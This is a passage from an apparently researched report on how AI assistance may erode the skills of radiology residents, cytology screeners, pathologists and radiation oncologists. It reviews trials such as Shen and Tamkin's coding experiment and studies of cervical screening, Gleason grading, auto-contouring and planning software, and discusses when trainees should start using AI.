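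A chatbot can both mark an image and discuss a resident's answer. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* (2026), first-year residents who studied with the chatbot did better on an exam soon afterwards than those who used traditional resources. Those who also discussed their work with a teacher did best, with the same total study time as the other groups. The trial cannot show how much of that advantage came from the teacher. The chatbot was also poor at interpreting still ultrasound images, a serious defect in a tutor for image reading. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

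The results with medical students are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes one trial in which training with AI helped students find hip fractures, especially those who started with low scores, and another in which it made no significant difference to how well students read chest X-rays. The students in the first trial practised on 100 cases and those in the second on only 15. The second task was also harder for the software, which had to look for several kinds of abnormality.

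*Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities* (2025) had the longest gap between training and retesting of these studies, at three months. Participants learned to obtain the right heart ultrasound images, not to interpret them. At three months, the traditionally taught group averaged 14.9 out of 25 and the AI-taught group 13.2. The difference among the groups was not statistically significant, but each had only about 20 people, so the trial could have missed a modest disadvantage from AI teaching.

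None of these trials cleanly tests the arrangement that the Brescia residents preferred, in which a resident commits to an answer, sees the AI's response and is later tested alone. No study appears to show never-skilling in radiology residents either. The concern rests on what researchers know about practice and feedback, and on experiments in other fields.

### An experiment with software engineers

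The clearest causal evidence comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of the engineers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write a complete and correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

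The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The difference reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but either would be a substantial loss.

A manager who looked only at the finished work would have preferred the AI group, because all of its members completed both tasks, while four of the 26 engineers without AI ran out of time on the second. The AI group was also about two minutes faster on average, though this difference could be due to chance. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, as saying that such workers are "basically borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves.

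The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an engineer most needs for checking AI's work. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the engineers without AI making more errors and having to fix them alone. This is plausible, and a resident learns in a similar way when someone corrects her own draft. But they had not planned to compare types of question, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

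They also watched screen recordings to see how people in the AI group had used the assistant.

| How the engineer used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
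| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. So AI may do little harm to learning if people use it to understand the work. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis does not show that these habits caused the better scores.

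The four engineers in the last row attempted the work and then asked the AI for feedback, much as the Brescia residents wanted to, yet they learned the least and took the longest. That should worry anyone who plans to use AI as a tutor. According to Shen and Tamkin, these engineers relied on the assistant to solve their problems rather than to clarify their understanding. A resident could do the same by drafting a report, looking at the AI's marks and adding whatever she had missed. To learn from the marks, she probably has to go back to the image and work out why she missed it.

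### Why the result may not carry over to radiology

The engineers were learning concepts and took the quiz minutes after the task, whereas a radiology resident learns to read images by viewing thousands of them over several years. A resident who looks at a marked nodule still sees an example of a nodule, while a programmer can copy a solution without thinking about it. Perceptual learning also benefits from quick feedback, so marks that appear after a resident has searched the image could help her more than finished code helps a programmer. The harm could also be greater in radiology, because residents use the same tools every day and may find it hard to build search habits later if they don't form them in training.

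The participants were also more like qualified radiologists learning a new type of scan than first-year residents. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior. They worked for a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as possible, and had no senior colleague reviewing their work. Hospital trainees have a supervisor and more reason to care about learning, although they may be just as rushed on a busy night shift.

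The experiment therefore makes never-skilling in radiology more plausible, but its 17-point gap is no guide to how large the effect would be.

### When to introduce AI

One option is for residents to become competent without AI before they use it. The best argument is that image-reading skill seems to grow fastest in the first year, so losing practice then would do the most harm. A resident who has already learned what a normal chest looks like also has some basis for rejecting a false mark from the AI. In the opinion article *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) recommend scheduled practice without digital aids, in which trainees are allowed to be slow and to struggle.

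Making residents wait to use AI until they are competent has drawbacks for patients and supervisors. The Singapore residents found more cancers with AI, so without it their seniors have to catch more misses. Nobody has established what score makes a resident competent enough to start using AI. Residents who wait too long will qualify with little practice at supervising the software.

Another option is to use AI from the start under close supervision. The best argument for this is that residents will work with these tools throughout their careers and should learn how they fail while an expert is there to point out the failures. Many trainees already use AI without such help. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey of trainee doctors in which 85.5% used AI tools and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. Early use also gives residents more chances for feedback when senior doctors are busy.

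AI could help trainees in some ways even while they read scans unaided. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* suggests that software could choose cases to fill gaps in a resident's experience, simulate on-call shifts and track weak areas.

Letting trainees use AI from the start of training depends heavily on the supervisor and on how well trainees know their own abilities. El Tarhouny and Farghaly point out that trainees often understand the technology better than their supervisors do. Tsim and colleagues argue that a single rule for a whole year group is too crude, because a trainee may be ready to use AI for one task but not for another. They want trainees to decide, task by task, whether to use AI, work alone or ask a human expert. But beginners are poor judges of what they can do. In a study that Tsim and colleagues cite, at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated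 their performance with simulated patients. A supervisor would therefore have to make many of these decisions for them.

The remaining option is to alternate, for example a month of reading with AI and then a month without. Residents would practise both ways of working, and the months without AI would show how well they read alone. A hospital could test this fairly easily by randomising the order of the blocks. But nobody seems to have run such a trial with radiology residents, and the colonoscopy studies of doctors who alternated disagree. In Poland, the doctors' unaided detection fell after AI was introduced, while in Yokohama it did not decline over three years. Those doctors were also already trained, so neither result shows how alternating affects someone still learning the skill.

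Enforcing the months without AI could be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in a second pilot about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers moved to a different recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. Even if a hospital switches off the AI's marks on scans, a resident can still ask a chatbot on her phone to draft the report.

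Of the three options, protecting unaided reading early in training seems best for radiology, because beginners have the most to learn from it and are the most likely to follow wrong AI advice. This is an inference from studies of perceptual learning and automation bias, since no trial has compared the options. It is also unclear how long the protected period should last, which probably depends on the task. The answer may differ for pathology and contouring.

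### What training bodies ask for

Professional bodies have so far concentrated on teaching residents about AI. According to *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, the European Society of Radiology recommends AI teaching from medical school through residency and into continuing education, with hands-on experience and critical evaluation of the tools. The recommendation leaves open how many cases a resident should read unaided. The review found wide variation between programmes and no consensus on what residents need to know about AI. There is also no validated certificate of competence in using it.

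Even basic instruction in AI is patchy. In a national survey of 155 radiology residents in Turkey, 84.5% had received no formal AI training. Researchers have mostly judged existing courses by how satisfied or confident participants feel. After one three-day course, for instance, residents rated their knowledge of AI more highly and 75% said the content applied to their work, but nobody tested whether they had got better at spotting the software's errors.

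The review proposes a more demanding assessment in which residents read cases with and without AI under supervision. They would record when they accepted, changed or rejected the AI's suggestions, and discuss the disagreements afterwards. A department could start now with cases whose answers it already knows. The supervisor would see how well residents read without AI and whether they can explain why they overrode it.

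## Pathologists: lessons from cervical screening and AI on tissue slides

Since the early 2000s, cervical screening laboratories have used computers to choose which cells a person looks at. In the UK and Australia, a different test has since eliminated most of their slides. Staff there have therefore already experienced both computerised searching and a steep fall in cases, changes that AI may bring to other image readers. They also work under unusually detailed rules for checking each reader.

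### How computers came to choose the cells

A cervical slide holds a thin layer of cells from the neck of the womb. In manual screening, a cytotechnologist (a laboratory scientist who specialises in cells) searches the whole slide under a microscope for the few cells that might be cancerous or precancerous. She can usually report a normal slide herself but passes a suspicious one to a pathologist.

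The first commercial automated system, PAPNET, dates from 1992, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*. It rechecked slides that a person had already called negative. The ThinPrep Imaging System, introduced about a decade later, examines the slide before the person does. Lane (2011) explains in *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* that it measures the size and staining of each cell's nucleus and how much of the cell the nucleus fills. It then selects 22 fields of view, each a small patch of the slide. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing abnormal in those fields, she can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest; otherwise she must review the whole slide. A rival system, FocalPoint GS, shows ten fields.

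The computer does most of the searching, and a person decides whether the cells it shows are abnormal. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared this method with manual reading on more than 48,000 slides in Greater Manchester. Laboratory staff read each slide both by hand and with one of the two systems. Reading with the computer was 8% less sensitive for moderate or severe precancer and cancer. If manual reading found 80 of every 100 such cases, reading with the computer would find about 74. In most of the missed cases, the abnormal cells were in the fields the system had chosen, but the screener had not recognised them.

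Speed is probably one reason, since screeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the computer. Elsheikh, a pathologist at the Cleveland Clinic, describes two American studies in which cytotechnologists worked progressively faster over three phases. They, too, mostly missed abnormalities that were visible in at least one of the displayed fields. Boredom may be another reason, since the Manchester screeners generally found computer-assisted reading more monotonous than reading by hand, which they preferred.

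A tool that takes over the search for abnormalities can therefore make its users worse at recognising them, at least while they use it. The trial did not measure whether the screeners also became worse at reading slides without the tool.

Other studies report better results for the imaging systems. *Does the ThinPrep Imaging System increase the detection of high-risk HPV-positive ASC-US* cites a report of 38% more high-grade abnormalities with the imager than with manual screening, as well as research that found the two methods equivalent. Imaging Technology News describes an Australian study of 55,164 women in which the imager found 1.3 more high-grade abnormalities per 1,000 women than the conventional smear. But the imager slides in the Australian study were also prepared with a newer method, which could explain some of the gain. A rise in reported abnormalities may also partly reflect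 a lower threshold for calling a slide abnormal. The Manchester trial is stronger evidence because it tested both methods on the same slides.

All of these systems are old by the standards of current AI. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* describes a newer one that analyses every cell on the slide and displays the important ones as a gallery of small tiles. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, which covers 700,000 women, reading with AI was more sensitive than manual reading, with little loss of specificity. Reading with AI can also be much quicker. One pathologist in *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system* took an average of 137 seconds per slide with a microscope and 44 with AI.

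So the Manchester result on accuracy may not hold for newer software. If anything, the worry about practice has grown, because a screener who works only from a gallery of cells never searches a slide.

### What changed when a virus test came first

Almost all cervical cancers develop after infection with human papillomavirus (HPV). In older screening programmes, someone looked at every woman's cells. With primary HPV testing, the laboratory first tests each sample for the virus, and someone looks at the cells only if the test is positive.

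This cuts the number of slides and greatly raises the share that are abnormal. About 5.5% of the slides in the Manchester trial were not normal, which would be 5,500 in a programme of 100,000 women. If, to use invented figures, 12% of the women tested positive for HPV and a third of those had abnormal cells, the laboratory would read 12,000 slides, of which 4,000 would be abnormal. Its staff would read 88% fewer slides but only 27% fewer abnormal ones, and the share of abnormal slides would rise from about one in 18 to one in three. AI triage of mammograms also raises the share of abnormal cases, though less sharply.

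In interviews for *The early impacts of primary HPV cervical screening implementation in Australia*, people who worked in the sector said that many laboratories had to make most of their cytologists redundant. The government then postponed the switch to primary HPV screening, and laboratories had to keep reading slides for another seven months. Some had to hire or train new cytologists for work that was about to disappear, which added to the workload and raised concerns about quality. The interviews show how hard it can be to get staff back once a laboratory has started to wind down, though they do not provide a count of jobs or errors.

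*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, said that HPV testing might also make screening software obsolete by reducing the workload. Wales had used such software since October 2012 to pick out slides that needed no full human reading. The Manchester trial had tested the same kind of function, which cleared 22% of slides and missed only 3.1% of the cases of moderate precancer or worse.

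It is hard to find good measurements of how the change affected the remaining readers' accuracy. If the prevalence effect holds here, these readers should miss a smaller share of abnormal slides and raise more false alarms, as with triaged mammograms. New readers may have a harder time because they see few ordinary slides to learn from.

The switch to HPV testing was probably better for patients overall, even though it left slide readers with less practice. *Technological advances* describes strong evidence that HPV testing protects women from invasive cancer better than examining cells does. It makes little sense to keep thousands of people practising a task only because they used to do it. But somebody still has to read the slides of women with the virus, so the programme needs fewer readers, and they must be as skilled as before.

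### Rules for checking each reader

American workload limits grew out of a scandal. In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cut-rate laboratories gave screeners an incentive to rush. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 followed, with a limit of 100 slides a day for each person. The regulation, as quoted in a comment to a federal advisory committee (Roberson, 2012), makes 100 an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a target. It also requires a supervisor to set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it every six months.

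The limit of 100 slides a day had no scientific basis, the cytopathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton (2010) in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. There is some evidence for having a limit, though. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, by Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, found that accuracy fell significantly when cytotechnologists using the ThinPrep imager screened more than that, but it studied only three of them.

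The limit is looser than it looks because of how laboratories count slides. Since 2010, they have counted a slide as half if the screener looks only at the fields the computer chose, and as one and a half if it also needs a full review. Someone who finds nothing abnormal can therefore screen 200 slides in a day. Elsheikh (2012) points out that the workload studies counted every slide as one. So the rule permits up to twice the workload at which accuracy began to fall in his own study.

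The American Society of Cytopathology considers this too high. In advice published in CAP Today, it recommends that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day by the official count. It also recommends that they review at least 15% of the computer's slides in full, because screeners who work faster tend to do fewer full reviews and find fewer abnormalities. The second recommendation is more relevant to AI because it keeps people searching whole slides.

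Some states set stricter limits. New York's is 80 cervical and other gynaecological slides a day, but in August 2026 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising it to 100. The proposal sensibly keeps the rule that laboratories must reassess a person's workload limit every three months, instead of every six, during their first year using an imaging device.

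Rescreening is meant to find what the first reader missed. Under the federal regulations (2013 copy on omb.report), a second person reviews 10% of the cases a screener has called negative, and the supervisor uses the result to set the screener's workload limit. New York has the same 10% rule for cytotechnologists, and it lets pathologists who screen slides themselves swap some with a colleague.

A 10% sample is small for judging one person. Suppose a screener reads 10,000 slides a year, 550 of them abnormal, and misses a fifth of the abnormal ones, or 110. The sample would include about 11 of her misses, and an equally good second reader would recognise about nine. Each six-month assessment would be based on four or five errors, too few to distinguish her reliably from a colleague who misses somewhat more.

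Moriarty credits workload limits, reviews of old slides and attention to each laboratory's rate of abnormal findings with improving cytology since 1988. She may well be right, since some screeners had quotas of more than 200 slides a day before then. But laboratories also adopted liquid-based slides, imaging and HPV tests in those years, so nobody can say how much the rescreening contributed. Enforcement of the workload limits is also uneven. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff reading too many slides.

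The individual proficiency test is the most direct check on a person's skill. The eCFR currently requires everyone who reads cervical slides to take a ten-slide test at least once a year, with a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 90%. Anyone who fails must take another ten-slide test within 45 days after the laboratory learns of the failure. After a second failure, the person needs extra training, and somebody else must re-examine all of their cervical slides until they pass a 20-slide test. If they fail that test, they must stop reading cervical slides until they have had at least 35 hours of formal teaching and passed another 20-slide test.

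These consequences are serious, but ten slides measure a screener's accuracy only roughly. If each slide counts equally, a screener who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance of passing on the first attempt. One who is right 85% of the time has a 54% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 79% chance of passing within two attempts.

Moriarty doubts that the test has improved quality. She told Paxton that it has mainly made people better at passing it. To keep the test fair, the organisers use slides on which at least 90% of laboratories agree, and those are rarely the ones that cause trouble in daily work. Michael Henry, then director of cytology at the Mayo Clinic, told Paxton that the first rounds removed some people who probably shouldn't have been screening, but that the benefit after that was uncertain.

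None of these rules was a response to lost practice. A workload limit stops people from reading too much, and a laboratory that has lost most of its slides will not reach it. A minimum volume, like the 5,000 mammograms a year that breast screening readers in England are expected to read, addresses lost practice more directly, although the evidence for any particular number is weak there too.

### AI on tissue slides

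A cervical screener makes much the same decision about every slide, while a pathologist who examines tissue makes several different ones. Duford's master's thesis, *Keeping the Pathologist Competent in the Age of AI* (2026), describes the overall change as a shift from interpreting evidence to supervising software. Pathologists lose more practice in some tasks than in others as a result.

A pathologist grades a prostate cancer by assigning its glands patterns from 3 to 5, depending on how far they have lost their normal shape, and adding two of the patterns to get a Gleason score. A tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 7, as does one that is mostly pattern 4 with some pattern 3, but the second is more dangerous. Software can label each gland and add up the area of each pattern. The pathologist still decides whether the tissue is cancerous and whether the labels fit the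 glands, but gets less practice at estimating how much of each pattern there is and at choosing between patterns before seeing the software's answer.

*Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* cites a study in which AI cut grading time by 22%, requests for extra stains by 21% and requests for second opinions by 39%. Some of the second opinions avoided were probably unnecessary. But asking a colleague is also how a pathologist learns that her grading has drifted from that of her colleagues, so if a laboratory requests fewer second opinions, some of this drift may go uncorrected.

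Looking for metastases in lymph nodes is closer to cervical screening, because most of the tissue is normal and a few stray cancer cells can change the treatment. When software marks suspicious clusters, the pathologist still judges whether they are cancer and what they mean for the patient. In *The Most Important AI Skill*, Chatzistamou (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an algorithm correctly finds cancer in a node, and the surgeon then calls to say that the node came from the wrong part of the body. The pathologist's knowledge of the case matters as much as ever in that situation. But when software does the searching, she doesn't practise it herself, and she doesn't practise judging whether she has looked carefully enough to call a node clean.

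Counting is the easiest task to give up. Software can count dividing cells, or cells that have taken up a particular stain, while the pathologist chooses the area and checks that the software is counting only tumour cells. She loses practice at estimating by eye, but people do that poorly anyway. Without AI, the participants in Rosbach's tumour cell experiment were off by more than 13 percentage points on average. The skill of recognising dividing cells is more worth keeping, because dying cells can look similar and she needs to notice when the software confuses the two.

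Most studies of these tools measure how pathologists perform while using them. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), AI made readers more accurate and about 17% faster, with the largest gains among junior readers. As with radiology residents, those gains don't show how junior readers would perform without AI.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, examined the errors more closely. Eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies, mostly from the larynx, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI suggested a diagnosis, from normal tissue to invasive cancer, and gave a confidence level. Across 312 readings of slides with cancer, the pathologists missed about 54 cancers without AI and 35 with it.

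In 19 of those 35 misses, the AI had been wrong too, and in five of the 19 the pathologist had correctly diagnosed the cancer without AI. The software had given all of these slides low confidence scores, but less experienced pathologists accepted its diagnosis of normal tissue or mild change. A specialist who made the same kind of mistake diagnosed severe precancer, an error less harmful to the patient. Some of the five reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists often change their diagnosis when they reread a difficult slide. Overall, the AI prevented many more misses than it could have caused.

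No published study appears to have measured how well pathologists diagnose without AI after months or years of using it. The search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found none, and an experiment with a two-week gap cannot show the effects of such long use. Pathologists who use AI on tissue slides may be losing skill, but no one has shown that they are.

### When trainee pathologists should start using AI

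Amal Asar, a consultant histopathologist in England, suggests introducing AI late in training, from around the fourth year, and under supervision (interview in The Pathologist, *Can We Keep Diagnostic Autonomy in an AI World*, 2026). By then, trainees should be able to diagnose independently, work at a microscope and cope when a scanner breaks or the power fails. For qualified pathologists, she proposes regular sessions without AI and a minimum number of hours at the microscope each year.

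Asar is less sure about examinations. Banning AI from them makes candidates show that they can diagnose alone, which they will need to do when the software is wrong. But she warns that an examination without AI could become an artificial obstacle if everyday work comes to depend on it. The history of the cytology proficiency test supports her concern, since people can become good at a test without becoming better at the job. The best compromise might be a two-part examination in which candidates diagnose one set of slides alone and another with software that makes some realistic mistakes.

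There are several objections to waiting until the fourth year. Combined residency in anatomical and clinical pathology lasts four years in the United States, so residents there would have only their final year to learn how the software fails. Asar herself says that consultants have less time to teach and that some trainees spend only a month or two in a subspecialty. AI could give those trainees more examples and explanations when no consultant is free.

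Using AI early in training may also help people learn. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on diagnosing nodules, some participants had full AI assistance for their first 15 cases and then lost it. They were right on 87.7% of the later cases, compared with 77.8% for participants who had never had AI. A third group, which had seen only highlighted nodules and an estimated chance of cancer, reached 82.4%. This is direct evidence that AI doesn't always get in the way of learning, but 15 cases can't show what happens to somebody who trains with AI for years. The result supports a short period of teaching with AI more than using AI on every case from the first day.

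Chatzistamou wants trainees to examine each case themselves before they see the software's answer, but she doesn't want programmes to keep AI out of training. For most tasks this seems better than a fixed year without AI, provided the trainee commits to a diagnosis first. A supervisor could still ban the software for a beginner who can't yet tell normal tissue from cancer.

Many programmes organise training around entrustable professional activities, which are tasks that a supervisor certifies a trainee to do unsupervised. In *Making Pathologists Ready for the New Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), Vos, Hebeda and colleagues propose a new one, "using AI in diagnostic pathology practice". It would cover how to evaluate and introduce the technology, and would require trainees to know their own strengths and limitations when working with it.

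They expect most of the existing activities to remain relevant, although they think AI could eventually take over examining slides and writing reports. Until then, it makes little sense to certify someone to use AI for a task she can't do herself, because she couldn't tell a good output from a bad one. Supervisors could certify trainees for each task separately, first without AI and then with it. A trainee might then let software count dividing cells in her second year but grade prostate cancer without it until her fourth.

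## Radiation oncologists: contouring and treatment planning

Certifying trainees one task at a time would also suit radiation oncology, because contouring is already done structure by structure. A resident may outline lungs well and still struggle to find the optic nerves. Departments' use of AI also varies by structure, and is mostly for healthy organs. *Auto-Contouring in Residency* (Thompson, 2025) cites a survey in which about half of radiation oncologists used auto-contouring for healthy organs at least half the time, while about 3% used it for tumour targets.

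### One patient from scan to approved plan

For the patient with throat cancer described earlier, the oncologist outlines the tumour with its margins and the healthy organs nearby. A dosimetrist, who specialises in designing treatment plans, then arranges the beams. A medical physicist makes sure the machine can deliver the plan, and the oncologist decides whether to approve it.

Auto-contouring software outlines the spinal cord, jaw and salivary glands before the radiation oncologist opens the scan. The oncologist then checks and corrects the outlines instead of drawing them.

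Tumour targets are harder to automate because the oncologist relies not only on the scan but also on her examination of the throat, the biopsy result and her knowledge of how this kind of cancer spreads. When the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) appeared, commercial systems did not outline the visible tumour, though some could draw wider target regions such as groups of lymph nodes. *Contouring in transition* (Vorbach, Putz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed radiation oncologists and physicists in German-speaking countries. Of the 107 who used AI contouring, 60 had software that could propose such regions, but only 24 said this saved time.

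Other software predicts the dose that a good plan would give each organ. A dosimetrist traditionally builds several plans to find out how far she can spare each organ without underdosing the tumour. For each plan, a dose–volume histogram shows how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. Suppose her plan gives at least 30 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) to 50% of a salivary gland, and the software predicts that a good plan could reduce this to 40%. She then knows to try again. But she no longer has to find out what is achievable by building several plans, which is how dosimetrists develop a feel for a good one.

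### How a few millimetres change the dose

Planners make the dose fall steeply at the edge of the target, so the effect of a misplaced outline depends on where it is:

change in dose ≈ fall in dose per millimetre × size of the error in millimetres

Suppose the dose beside the tumour falls by 4 gray per millimetre, and the spinal cord, as drawn, receives at most 40 gray, under a limit of 45. If the real edge of the cord is 3 mm closer to the tumour than the outline, it receives about 52 gray. Where the dose falls by only 0.3 gray per millimetre, the same error adds less than 1 gray. (These numbers are invented.)

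The histogram would not show the overdose, because the planning system calculates the histogram from the outline of the cord, not from the cord itself. This kind of contouring error therefore makes the plan look better than it is.

Outlining an organ too large also does harm, because the planner may sacrifice coverage of the tumour to protect tissue outside the organ. Errors in the target's outline matter most when the target is small. An outline that falls 1 mm short all round misses 27% of a spherical tumour 2 cm across, but only 10% of one 6 cm across. The safety margin may still cover the missed tissue, but the Royal College points out that daily imaging has allowed departments to shrink these margins, so they now offer less protection against contouring errors.

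Most studies of contouring report the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (volume of outline A + volume of outline B)

A score of 1 means the outlines are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. In the example above, the same 1 mm error scores 0.84 for the small tumour and 0.95 for the large one. If software outlines an organ perfectly on 38 of 40 slices, each 2.5 mm thick, but omits the last two, the score is about 0.97, even though the last 5 mm of the organ has no protection. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a set of contours is safe.

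### Drawing a contour and correcting one

To outline a parotid gland, the large salivary gland in front of the ear, the oncologist has to find the top and bottom scan slices that show it, tell it apart from the neighbouring muscle and follow its edge past the jaw. If software has already outlined it, she has to judge whether the outline is good enough.

The Royal College of Radiologists treats reviewing auto-contours as a separate skill that needs its own training. Auto-contours usually have smooth edges and believable shapes, which makes some errors hard to see. The existing contour can also influence where the reviewer thinks the edge is, an effect called anchoring. Software makes different mistakes from people. It may end the spinal cord contour too early, leave bowel gas out of the bowel contour, skip a slice or fail to follow an oesophagus that a tumour has pushed aside. Metal implants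 and earlier surgery can also cause errors.

The college advises clinicians to correct an outline only if the change would affect treatment, and warns against reshaping it just to make it look hand-drawn. Some early evidence suggests that people edit both too little and too much. A study in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO), found that colleagues gave lower ratings to contours from people who edited very little or a great deal.

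An oncologist who draws well can therefore still be a poor reviewer. Likewise, years of correcting outlines would probably leave an oncologist out of practice at drawing them from scratch. Some tools offer a compromise. *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer* describes software that takes a clinician's outline of a tumour on one or a few slices and extends it to the rest. The clinician still has to find the tumour and decide where its edge is, but on far fewer slices.

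### Gains in consistency and time

Clinicians often disagree when they draw contours by hand. John Kang and three colleagues, arguing for AI in *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate*, attribute this to differences in training, experience, fatigue and how they interpret guidelines. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025), two oncologists outlined the target for 15 patients. The average Dice score between their outlines rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 when they started from AI contours.

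As with the residents in Brescia, some of this agreement may come only from seeing the same suggestion. To show that the contours improved, researchers need to compare them with a separate standard.

*Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy* (Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues, 2024) reports the ELAISA study, which enrolled 97 radiation oncologists at 23 institutions in low- and middle-income countries. The researchers randomised whole institutions to contour by hand or with AI. Participants outlined eight healthy organs on head and neck scans before and after an online teaching session, and the researchers compared their contours with a consensus among experts who had not seen the AI contours.

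Before the teaching, AI raised the median Dice score by 0.10 for the oral cavity, 0.07 for the parotid gland and 0.05 for the optic nerve. AI also cut the median time to draw the jawbone by 6.6 minutes before the teaching and 9.4 minutes after it. Teaching without AI clearly improved the contouring of only two of the eight organs.

AI also prevented some gross errors. About 2.5% of the hand-drawn contours had a Dice score below 0.4, compared with 0.2% of the AI-assisted ones. Five hand-drawn contours, about one for every 18 patients, missed the organ entirely. Having oncologists draw more contours by hand risks more of these errors.

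The time savings are less certain. The platform counted only the time participants spent drawing with the mouse button held down, so it left out looking at the scan, which is most of the work of checking. Clinicians do report savings in practice. In Vorbach's survey, 89% of AI users said it saved time on healthy organs, and the most common estimate was 11 to 20 minutes per case. The Society of Radiographers' *AI auto contouring in radiotherapy* cites a study with a far larger saving, from three hours to six minutes.

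The ELAISA participants submitted 24% of the AI contours without any changes. This is reasonable when a contour is already good, but only 30% of the unedited contours scored above the average for the same case and study group, so participants who corrected the AI contours probably improved many of them. The study did not include deliberately wrong AI contours, and Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how bad a contour would have to be before clinicians rejected it.

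ELAISA could also have measured deskilling but did not. Both groups contoured again two weeks after the teaching and then six months later, but everyone had AI in those rounds. One hand-drawn case at six months would have shown whether the group that had used AI throughout drew worse than the other. But participants outlined only one case per round, so any difference would have depended mostly on their ordinary work. Of the 94 who answered the questionnaire, 40 regularly used auto-contouring, but the paper does not compare their hand-drawn contours with those of other participants.

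Other studies also measure only the immediate help from AI. In one, included in the systematic review *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, eight oncologists outlined tumours by hand and, at least two weeks later, edited AI contours of the same tumours.

### A year with planning software

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of AI and skill in radiation oncology. It followed clinicians at a hospital group with five sites in North America through the first 12 months of routine use of a commercial planning system. The system, called RadPlan in the paper, proposed an initial dose plan for clinicians to review and adjust.

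The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers logged use of the software, held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. They looked for recurring themes in 63 hours of transcripts.

In the early months, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But by about the third month, some clinicians were uneasy. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was off in a complex plan, but now did so less often. A physicist said all the software's suggestions, even imperfect ones, had begun to look right to him. Ehsan and colleagues call this "intuition rust".

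They also saw some changes in behaviour. One dosimetrist normally built three or four candidate plans by hand, but often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. She made no errors, and her plans stayed within acceptable limits. Clinicians were more careful with unusual cases, and one senior oncologist ignored the software altogether for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even on complex cases.

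By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to create a plan without AI. They managed it, but it took longer than it used to.

This exercise is the closest the study came to testing unaided skill, but it is very weak evidence. The paper reports no times and no measure of the plans' quality, and the researchers had not timed the same people before RadPlan arrived. Planning in front of colleagues at a workshop may be slower anyway. The paper also attributes a comment about having "unlearned" some techniques to a physicist, although it describes the exercise as one for dosimetrists.

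| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Planning 15% faster, plans slightly better | Hospital measurements, without the underlying figures |
| Fewer alternative plans | One dosimetrist observed and interviewed, with similar behaviour reported in several others |
| Duller intuition | Clinicians' own accounts |
| Slower planning by hand | At least three dosimetrists' own accounts and an informal exercise without published times |
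| Near-misses linked to lost skill | Stories told in a workshop, without published details |

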